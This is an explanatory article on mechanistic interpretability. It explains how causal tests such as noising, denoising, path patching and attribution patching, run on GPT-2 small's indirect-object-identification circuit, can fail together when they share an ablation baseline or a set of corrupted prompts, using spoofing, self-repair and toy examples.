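# Correlated errors in causal tests that share an ablation baseline or a set of corrupted prompts

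## Which causal tests are run on a model component, and what do they share?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks by working out what their internal parts do. Its main tool is the causal test, in which a researcher changes one part of the network during a run, lets the rest of the network respond, and observes how the output changes. A single test rarely settles a question, so researchers run several on the same part and tend to treat agreement between them as strong evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the tests could have failed independently. Tests that share an ingredient can all fail for the same reason, so their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than a single test.

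### The model and the task

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each position, which the layers update, is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, MLP layers process the vector at each position separately, and both add their outputs to the residual stream. The model uses the final vector to compute a logit for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A *component* is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer or a connection between two of them. Its *activation* is the vector it produces on a given prompt.

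The running example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It remains a common test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give this pair of prompts:

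- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"
- Corrupted: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for"

The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, which is continuing the sentence with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The corrupted prompt replaces the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones, so no name repeats and there is no right answer. Wang and colleagues call the collection of such sentences the ABC distribution, which is the *corrupted-prompt set* here. Other corruptions of the same sentence trace other information.

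Wang and colleagues proposed a *circuit* for the task, a subset of components and connections thought to carry it out. It has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before. Four "S-Inhibition" heads bring that information to the end of the sentence, where "Name Mover" heads use it to copy the name that wasn't repeated. One S-Inhibition head is 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero). A *role claim* is the precise statement under test, such as "Head 8.6 carries information about which name is repeated."

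To score the model, researchers mostly use the *logit difference*:

$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The logit difference between the two names averages 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 clean prompts. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of a component that only indicates a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric more than the alternatives but warn of a false positive. If a corrupted run gives the wrong name a high probability, any patch that damages the model indiscriminately lowers that name's logit and so improves the score.

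### What goes in place of the activation

*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation to remove its contribution. The replacement value is the *ablation baseline*. $A(x)$ is the activation of component $A$ on prompt $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on $x$ when a researcher sets that activation to $a$. The types of ablation differ only in $a$. The formulas below follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). In them, $D$ is the distribution of task prompts and $\pi(x)$ is a corrupted version of $x$.

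| Ablation | Value $a$ in $M_A(x,a)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim D}[A(X')]$ |
| Resample | $A(X')$, for a random prompt $X'$ from $D$ |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim D}[A(\pi(X'))]$ |
| Optimal | $a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$ |

Zero is the simplest ablation value, but it is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the averaged prompts and removes what varies. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so a mean over IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that Wang and colleagues wanted to remove. They therefore averaged over ABC prompts with the same sentence template, which makes their baseline a counterfactual mean.

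Counterfactual ablation is resample ablation with a matched prompt. The replacement value depends on $x$ and can carry some information about it, so Li and Janson class the method as partial ablation. They propose optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to find the constant that minimizes the average loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how far the ablated output is from the original. No other baseline that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss.

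### The tests

*Noising* puts corrupted activations into a clean run. If the logit difference drops, the model needed the component's normal activation to keep up the behaviour. The effect on one pair of prompts is

$$I = LD\big(M_A(x_{\text{clean}},\,A(x_{\text{corr}}))\big) - LD\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big).$$

Noising is another name for counterfactual ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda list noising and resample ablation as one technique, and they give "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "causal mediation analysis" as other names for activation patching, the wider family. Two papers that use different names from this list may be describing the same computation.

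*Denoising* instead puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs: one on the clean prompt to store the activations, one on the corrupted prompt, and another on the corrupted prompt with a single stored activation restored. If the behaviour comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda consider an output that needs both A and B. Noising either one breaks the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If A or B alone is enough, denoising either one restores the output, while noising only one has no effect.

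*Path patching* replaces a component's output only for chosen destinations. Wang and colleagues, for example, replaced a head's output along its direct paths to the Name Movers' queries (the vectors that determine where those heads attend) and left its other paths unchanged. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. The experimenter hypothesizes which paths matter, and every other path receives its input from a different prompt. By default, all of those other paths share one prompt.

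*Attribution patching* estimates the noising effect from a gradient:

$$\hat I = \big(A(x_{\text{corr}})-A(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial LD}{\partial A}\bigg|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, but this introduces an error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error's leading term as $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, and they trace most of it to nonlinearities later in the network. On a task of completing Python docstrings, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in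 *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found only a weak match between estimated and exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between the two in one robot-control model. On GPT-2, four components account for 80% of the error, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

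In the last common test, the researcher ablates everything outside a circuit and checks how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any test of this kind:

- how finely the researcher divides the model, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether the ablation applies to components, to connections or to whole branches from input to output
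- the replacement value
- the token positions
- the direction, which either destroys the clean signal or restores it
- the set, which is either the circuit or everything outside it

Among seven earlier studies, no two used the same combination of methodological choices, and a given circuit's score changed considerably with these choices.

Raw effects are hard to compare across prompts and tasks, so researchers usually divide them by a reference quantity. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) treats this as standard practice. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda use

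$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corr}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corr}}},$$

where 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full restoration. For noising, the share of the logit difference lost has the same denominator. The circuit test divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's.

The denominator also depends on the corrupted prompts. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in ABC prompts, so $LD_{\text{corr}}$ should average about zero. If the corrupted prompt instead makes "John" the right answer, $LD_{\text{corr}}$ turns negative and the denominator roughly doubles. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues calculate "proportion explained" by dividing by the effect of swapping the entire input, and they point out that a very large denominator can bring even a poor hypothesis close to 100%.

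### What the tests have in common

The table shows six tests as a researcher might run them on IOI.

| Test | Ablation baseline | Corrupted-prompt set | Clean prompts | Metric | Normalising denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of a head | Zero | None | IOI | LD | Clean LD |
| Noising a head | Head's activation on the matched ABC prompt | ABC | IOI | LD | Clean LD minus corrupted LD |
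| Denoising a head | ABC activations everywhere except at the head | ABC | IOI | LD | Clean LD minus corrupted LD |
| Path patching from a head | Head's activation on the matched ABC prompt | ABC | IOI | LD | Clean LD minus corrupted LD |
| Attribution patching | Head's activation on the matched ABC prompt | ABC | IOI | LD | Clean LD minus corrupted LD |
| Keeping the circuit, ablating the rest | Mean activation over ABC prompts | ABC | IOI | LD | Clean LD |

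Noising, path patching and attribution patching have identical entries in every column. Path patching differs from noising in the route that the replacement takes. Attribution patching uses a gradient to approximate the noising result. This approximation error is specific to attribution patching and can make its scores differ a good deal from the exact ones, but it doesn't protect against a bad corrupted prompt. If the prompt makes the exact test misleading, the gradient approximates a misleading result. All six tests also divide by nearly the same number, even where their denominators are defined differently, because the corrupted logit difference is near zero with ABC prompts. Only zero ablation doesn't use the ABC prompts, and it still shares the clean prompts and the metric with the other tests.

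Suppose a researcher tests the role claim about head 8.6. Noising the head lowers the logit difference, and so does path patching from the head to the Name Movers. Attribution patching ranks the head near the top. The circuit test gives a good score with the head inside the circuit and a clearly worse one without it. All four tests support the claim, but they all used the same baseline, the activation on the matched ABC prompt (Miller and colleagues also ran the circuit test with ABC activations). Suppose further that this vector itself disrupts the Name Movers, regardless of what information the head normally supplies. The logit difference would then fall in all four tests even if head 8.6 carried nothing about repeated names, and the four results would reflect a single effect. A flaw in a common ingredient that pushes every test using it towards the same wrong verdict is a *shared artefact*.

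The numbers in that example are imaginary, but the arrangement is common. Wang and colleagues used the ABC prompts for all their knockouts (their word for ablations) and for the path patching with which they traced the circuit, so the 87% score and the discovery of the heads behind it depend on the same set of sentences. They also gathered evidence that does not depend on these prompts. They examined where the heads attend on unaltered prompts, and they checked from the weights that the Name Movers copy names in general. They also wrote new sentences in which both names repeat, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts.

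Papers usually combine results like these informally, as converging evidence. Wang and colleagues present theirs one after another without quantifying their combined strength. Heimersheim and Nanda come closest to a rule when they advise researchers to compute several metrics, reasoning that agreement among all of them is stronger evidence than any one alone. That is probably right, but metrics computed on one patched run share the whole run, including its baseline and prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda don't say how much stronger the evidence becomes.

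## How can one ablation baseline make several tests wrong together?

In the invented case of head 8.6, the replacement vector disrupted the Name Movers, and in four tests this disruption looked like evidence about the head. Li and Janson argue that, in general, replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing.

*Deletion*, the effect a researcher wants to measure, is the loss of the original activation's information about the prompt, which later components used. *Spoofing* is the harm caused by the inserted value. That value may fit a different prompt, so that the later layers compute roughly what they would have computed for that prompt. It may also conflict with the information in the untouched components. The later layers then receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, so they were never trained to respond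 to it sensibly.

Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs and relies entirely on component $A$ to tell them apart. Without information from $A$, it should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ (measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). If a researcher instead inserts $A$'s activation from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so the whole difference in loss comes from spoofing.

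### The smallest possible loss gap

Li and Janson's name for the average loss that optimal ablation minimizes is the *loss gap*. For a fixed replacement value $a$,

$$\Delta(a)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big).$$

At the optimal constant $a^*$ the gap is $\Delta_{\text{opt}}=\Delta(a^*)$, and the proof that no ablation independent of the prompt can do better is short. Let $R$ be the replacement value, possibly random, drawn without regard to the prompt $X$. Because $R$ is independent of $X$, learning that $R=a$ says nothing about which prompt the model is processing, and the average loss in that case is simply $\Delta(a)$. Averaging over the possible values of $R$ gives

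$$\Delta_R=\mathbb{E}_R\big[\Delta(R)\big]\;\ge\;\min_a\Delta(a)=\Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

Counterfactual ablation falls outside the proof because its replacement value depends on the prompt.

The loss gap of any fixed value therefore splits into two parts:

$$\Delta(a)=\Delta_{\text{opt}}+S(a),\qquad S(a)\ge 0.$$

Li and Janson attribute the excess $S(a)$ entirely to spoofing, because $a^*$ produces a lower loss than $a$ without giving the model any more information about the prompt. Some spoofing may also remain in $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, because if a component normally carries exact information about the prompt, there may be no value that the later layers treat as "unknown".

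This split explains why the error recurs. $S(a)$ depends on the inserted value and on how the later layers respond to it, so a second knockout with the same value contains the same excess. Path patching sends the value along fewer routes and picks up the part of the excess that travels along them. Using more prompts makes the estimate of $\Delta(a)$ more precise but doesn't remove $S(a)$ from it. Resampling doesn't cancel the excess either, because $S(a)$ is never negative, so its average over many values of $a$ is zero only if every value is optimal.

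Li and Janson measured all this on IOI for 156 components of GPT-2 small, its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers.

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
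| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing makes up about 89% of the measured effect under zero ablation, 82% under resample ablation and 67% under mean ablation. The last column compares how the methods rank the components. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and is less likely to insert conflicting information. However, counterfactual ablation also has some spoofing. The median component's counterfactual gap is close to the optimal one, but the average over all components is more than eight times as large, so a minority of components must have far larger gaps.

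Spoofing also distorts the test that keeps a circuit and ablates the rest. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer connections than the manual IOI circuit and a loss gap 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Li and Janson conclude that the older baselines made the manual circuit look worse than it is, because the ablated components outside it fed it misleading values. Harm from the baseline therefore makes a component look more important in a knockout, but usually makes a circuit look less complete in a circuit test.

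Zero ablation can make a circuit look better than it is for a reason unrelated to the circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests circuits, the sets of components that its method identifies as responsible for a prediction. When the circuit was removed, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When only the circuit was kept, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with everything else set to zero, but in 3% with resampled values. Zeroing also deleted the components that normally push against the predicted word, so the word's logit could end up higher than in the intact model.

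### A toy network

A network small enough to work by hand shows several tests going wrong at once. It has a component $A$, another component that computes $g(x)$ from the input, and the output

$$y(x)=\text{ReLU}(A-3)\times g(x),$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. $A$ equals 5 on every input, so the normal output is $2g(x)$. The role claim is that $A$ carries information about $x$. It is false, since a constant can't carry information about anything.

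A researcher tests the claim in three ways. The first test ablates $A$. The second ablates only the path from $A$ into the ReLU. The third compares a circuit containing both components with one containing only $g$, ablating everything outside each circuit.

| Test | Output with zero | Output with mean or resample |
|---|---|---|
| Knock out $A$ | 0 | $2g(x)$ |
| Ablate the path from $A$ to the ReLU | 0 | $2g(x)$ |
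| Keep only $g$ | 0 | $2g(x)$ |
| Keep $A$ and $g$ | $2g(x)$ | $2g(x)$ |

With zero as the baseline, all three tests support the claim. The knockout and the path ablation both destroy the output, and the circuit works only when it includes $A$. With a mean or resampled baseline, none of the tests supports the claim, because $A$ is 5 on every input and the replacement changes nothing. Attribution patching with a zero baseline would also wrongly support the claim. The gradient of the output with respect to $A$ is $g(x)$, so the estimated change is $(0-5)\,g(x)=-5g(x)$, two and a half times the true drop.

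The optimal constant here is also 5, so $\Delta_{\text{opt}}=0$ and the entire zero-ablation gap is spoofing, because there was no information to delete. The three verdicts under zero ablation agree because they all come from evaluating $\text{ReLU}(0-3)$, and more inputs would not change them. The three verdicts under mean ablation are correct, but they also all come from a single calculation, $\text{ReLU}(5-3)$.

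The further a real component's average activation is from zero, the more the component resembles $A$. Zero ablation removes that average along with the variation around it (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). How much this matters varies by model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most closely tied to each of several grammatical phenomena, once with zeros and once with means, and correlated the two sets of accuracy drops. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The first five models have mean activations of around 0.0001 or less, while those of GPT-2 often differ significantly from zero.

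A common robustness check is to repeat a zero-ablation experiment with mean ablation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for its main experiments. This can expose an error in GPT-2, where the means differ substantially from zero. But if a model's means are almost zero, both ablations insert nearly the same value, and the second test would agree with the first even if the first were wrong.

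### What mean and resample ablation leave in place

Suppose the role claim about the toy network were instead that $A$ keeps the output switched on. That claim is true, and every test with a mean or resampled value would miss it. Resample ablation, like mean ablation, preserves whatever is constant across the prompts, so all tests that use either are blind to the same things. (Whether zero and mean ablation then answer different questions is a separate matter.)

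*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a real component of this sort. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, which makes the circuits small enough to read. In the circuit that closes a quoted string, an attention head uses a constant positive query at the last token to attend to the opening quotation mark. When they fixed that query at a constant over the whole pretraining distribution, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for zeroing the attention output. A mean ablation of the query would therefore show almost no effect, although the head needs the query to work.

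Tests that patch between paired prompts miss more, because the replacement preserves everything the two prompts have in common. One of the Python tasks is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable name changes from pair to pair, but both prompts in a pair use the same one. Patching from one prompt to the other therefore never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token, and that part would appear irrelevant in every patching test on these pairs. Gao and colleagues found that patching made it easier to get good scores with circuits they considered unsatisfying.

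Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation instead. For each of 20 tasks, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss while all other nodes are fixed at their mean over the pretraining data. The paper defends this choice against three objections from proponents of the stricter method of causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can be set to any value it takes in pretraining without harm. Using only the mean is a weaker requirement, and in their early experiments it was much easier to meet.

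The first objection is that mean ablation can push the model into a state that no real input produces. Gao and colleagues reply that this only matters if the circuit depends on the nodes declared irrelevant, and that even then an implausible state should hurt performance much more often than help it. The second objection is that mean ablation has unpredictable effects on the score. They reply that it may add variance and make circuits look worse on average, but is unlikely to make them look better than they are. The third objection is that mean ablation removes variation that the model needs. They respond with a second test, in which they ablated the circuit itself, left everything else running, and found that performance collapsed. They say that this result reduces the danger without eliminating it, and acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

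The defence is reasonable for the test it mainly concerns. If a bad baseline usually does damage, a circuit that scores well despite it has passed a harder test than necessary. But in the second test, which also uses mean ablation, damage from the baseline makes the circuit look more necessary than it is. The claim that accidents rarely help is also less reassuring when an algorithm searches for the set of nodes with the lowest loss, because the search can select the rare accidents that do help. Neither test can detect a constant that the model depends on, because the mean supplies it in both.

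### Backup components

Some shared false negatives don't depend on the baseline. If a model has a spare component that takes over when another is removed, the removal has little effect, whatever replacement value is used.

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in the IOI circuit when they ablated the Name Mover heads and "backup" heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole layers during factual recall, where one attention layer compensates for the knockout of another by increasing its own effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains much of the compensation in IOI. Without the Name Movers, backup heads attend more to the names they copy. Other heads, which normally lower a name's logit when they attend to it, attend to it less.

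In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed that this *self-repair* also occurs for single heads on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the total change in that logit after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

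Part of the repair, perhaps 30%, requires no backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, then with nothing else downstream

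$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and the divisor ratio is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.31, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Changing the baseline doesn't remove the effect. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of those tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. If all three ablations showed a small effect here, their agreement would be weak evidence that the head matters little, because the same rescaling lowers all three results.

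A backup component is even harder to detect than the component it replaces. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating three Name Movers changed the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone as a useless component. Any score calculated from these quantities must then rate the two equally. Single ablation and attribution patching are both such scores, so they will make the same mistake on such a backup.

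In practice the scores did a little better than that. Gong and colleagues tested how well various methods ranked the eight documented backups above the other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablation scored 0.603, attribution patching scored 0.650, and the best method that worked on the intact model scored 0.665. Their own method, which first removes the Name Movers and then ranks each head by how much its ablation effect has grown, scored 0.941. These results cast some doubt on Li and Janson's view that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity. Li and Janson do concede that optimal ablation might activate such mechanisms.

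The most general account so far treats backups as one case of interaction between components. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising a component differ by an exact amount:

$$\underbrace{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{noised}}}_{\text{loss from noising}}=\underbrace{LD_{\text{denoised}}-LD_{\text{corr}}}_{\text{gain from denoising}}+\text{INT}.$$

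The interaction term INT measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. It is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and it can grow as the activations on the two prompts diverge.

In GPT-2 small, restoring Name Mover 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing it from a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Because of this interaction of −2.281, the head ranks first in denoising but twelfth in noising. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers fall from ranks 4–12 in denoising to ranks 15–128 in noising. A researcher who relied only on noising would underrate all five heads, and repeating the test on new prompts of the same kind would reproduce the error.

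Takeover after a knockout doesn't explain every such case. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of those four heads had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were knocked out. If the heads were simply standing in for the Name Movers, their effects should have grown after the knockout. Other backups did behave as expected, with head 10.2's effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 and head 11.2 switching from hurting the task to helping it. Gong and colleagues' success with the eight backups as a group doesn't contradict these results, because they zeroed heads and measured changes in the whole output distribution.

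Denoising can also miss heads that matter. Nine heads in the IOI circuit help detect that a name has occurred before. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26, but denoising leaves out eight of them. With ABC prompts, the corrupted run contains no repeated name, so restoring only one of these heads recovers little of the model's performance. The S-Inhibition heads, including 8.6, have the same problem to a lesser degree, with denoising effects between −0.02 and 0.25.

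Interactions between groups of components can also change the conclusion about a whole circuit. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit with activations from ABC prompts, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. The heads outside the circuit increased the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact. Once the circuit was ablated, they shifted the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raised the logit difference by 1.08.

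## How can one set of corrupted prompts make several tests wrong together?

When the value that replaces an activation comes from another prompt, the choice of prompt can also cause shared errors. Patching misses any component that handles only what the two prompts have in common, such as the part of Gao and colleagues' Python circuit that copies the shared variable name. Noising, denoising, path patching and attribution patching all miss these components.

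For a component $A$, the difference in activation is

$$\delta=A(x_{\text{corr}})-A(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Suppose $A$ has the same activation on both prompts, so that $\delta=0$. Noising and denoising then both replace the activation with an identical copy, and path patching sends that copy along fewer routes. Attribution patching multiplies $\delta$ by a gradient, which gives zero however large the gradient is. All four tests give exactly zero, even if the model would fail without $A$.

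### What each corruption traces

For IOI, Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table below shows only the three names in each prompt, in order. Its last column adds what the corrupted prompt still shares with the clean one.

| Change | Names | What patching traces | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
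| None (clean prompt) | John, Mary, John | | |
| New names in the same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves | The first name repeats |
| The other name repeats | John, Mary, Mary | The indirect object's name and position | The first two names and their order; one of them repeats |
| The two names trade places throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The indirect object's name, but not its position | The first name repeats and the second is the answer |
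| No name repeats | John, Mary, Alice | What is specific to IOI, such as that a name repeats at all | The first two names and their order |
| All names change and none repeats | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All relevant components | The rest of the sentence; a name comes next |

When the last name changes from "John" to "Mary" between the two prompts, patching traces which name is the indirect object and where that name appears. A head might only mark the last name as one that has occurred before. The last name is a repeat in both prompts, so the mark would be the same in both and all four tests would give zero. If the last name in the corrupted prompt were "Alice" instead, the mark would be missing from the corrupted run, and noising the head would remove it from the clean run.

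Those zeros are correct evidence against the claim that the head distinguishes John from Mary, but misleading evidence against the claim that it detects repetition. The claim that head 8.6 carries information about which name is repeated is similarly ambiguous, because the head might represent the repeated name as "John" or as "the first name". With the corruption "Alice, Bob, Alice", a head that recorded only "the first name" would have the same activation on the original and corrupted prompts. All four tests would then give evidence against the claim, even though it is true in the second sense.

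Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several corrupted sets when a task can vary in several ways. In their invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompts replace both words at random, noising finds the head and the neuron but doesn't show which of them depends on which word. Two further sets, one replacing only "Nobel" and one replacing only "Peace", would show this.

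They also suggest small changes for exploring a model, because these narrow down what each component tracks, and broad changes for confirming a whole circuit. The ABC prompts make a broad change, which leaves fewer components undetected but makes a positive result less specific. A head may respond to ABC corruption because it tracks the names, their order or the repetition, so a large effect for head 8.6 doesn't by itself show which of these it tracks.

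### Differences the researcher didn't intend

A corruption can also change something the researcher didn't mean to test. Components that track this accidental change will then look important in every test that uses the corruption.

Here is a constructed example with two components, $R$ and $P$. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is

$$LD=R+P.$$

$R$ depends on which name is repeated, and equals $+2$ for "John" and $-2$ for "Mary". $P$ depends only on the order of the first two names and slightly favours the second. It equals $+1$ if the second name is "Mary" and $-1$ if it is "John". The role claim, that $P$ carries information about which name is repeated, is false.

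To change which name repeats, a researcher swaps the two names throughout the prompt. This also reverses the order of the first two names. A better-matched prompt would change only the final name.

| Prompt | Names | $R$ | $P$ | $LD$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John, Mary, John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Names exchanged | Mary, John, Mary | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Only the last name changed | John, Mary, Mary | −2 | 1 | −1 |

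The tests of $P$ give these results:

| Test | Names exchanged | Only the last name changed |
|---|---|---|
| Noising $P$: drop in $LD$ | 2 | 0 |
| Denoising $P$: gain in $LD$ | 2 | 0 |
| Path patching from $P$ to the output: drop in $LD$ | 2 | 0 |
| Attribution patching of $P$: estimated drop | 2 | 0 |
| Keeping only $R$ and ablating $P$: remaining $LD$ | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the names exchanged, the first four tests all attribute a third of the total effect of 6 to $P$, and the circuit test makes $P$ look necessary, so all five tests agree on a false claim. All five give the right answer when only the last name is changed. The exchanged prompt is unsuitable only for this role claim. It appears in Heimersheim and Nanda's table as a way to trace the indirect object's name while its position stays fixed.

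Other accidental differences between the original and corrupted prompts are harder to see. If a corrupted name takes up two tokens instead of one, every later token moves one position, and components that track absolute position will respond. If the replacement names are rarer than the originals, components sensitive to word frequency will respond. Zhang and Nanda paired factual prompts of equal token length, which prevents shifts in position but not differences in word frequency.

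### Gaussian noise and replaced names

Adding random noise to a prompt changes many things that researchers don't intend to test. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. They added Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key words, then restored clean activations. Researchers have since largely switched to corrupted prompts made of real words, partly because of Zhang and Nanda's 2023 comparison of the two methods.

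Zhang and Nanda compared noise with *symmetric token replacement*, which substitutes a similar word of the same token length. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors. For IOI, both methods corrupted the second "John", which token replacement changed to "Mary". They then restored one head of GPT-2 small at a time, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

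The table shows which heads in the known circuit each combination of corruption and metric detected. Duplicate Token heads and induction heads help detect repeated names, and Negative Name Movers lower the correct name's logit.

| Corruption and metric | Name Movers (3) | S-Inhibition (4) | Duplicate Token (2) | Induction (2) | Negative Name Movers (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, logit difference | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
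| Replacement, probability | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| Replacement, KL divergence | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, logit difference | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, probability | none | 7.9, 8.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, KL divergence | none | 7.9, 8.6 | none | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |

With noise, head 0.10 also appeared to hurt the task on two of the metrics. Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps by attending from the second "John" back to the first. Under noise this attention largely disappeared, probably because a head in the first layer receives the noisy vectors directly.

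Noise also made the Name Movers behave abnormally. On clean prompts, they gave the indirect object an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacement preserved this pattern with the two names' roles reversed, but noise split the attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' values raised the normalised logit difference, where 1 is full recovery, to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, but they call their evidence tentative. This concern resembles spoofing, except that the problem starts with the corrupted prompt.

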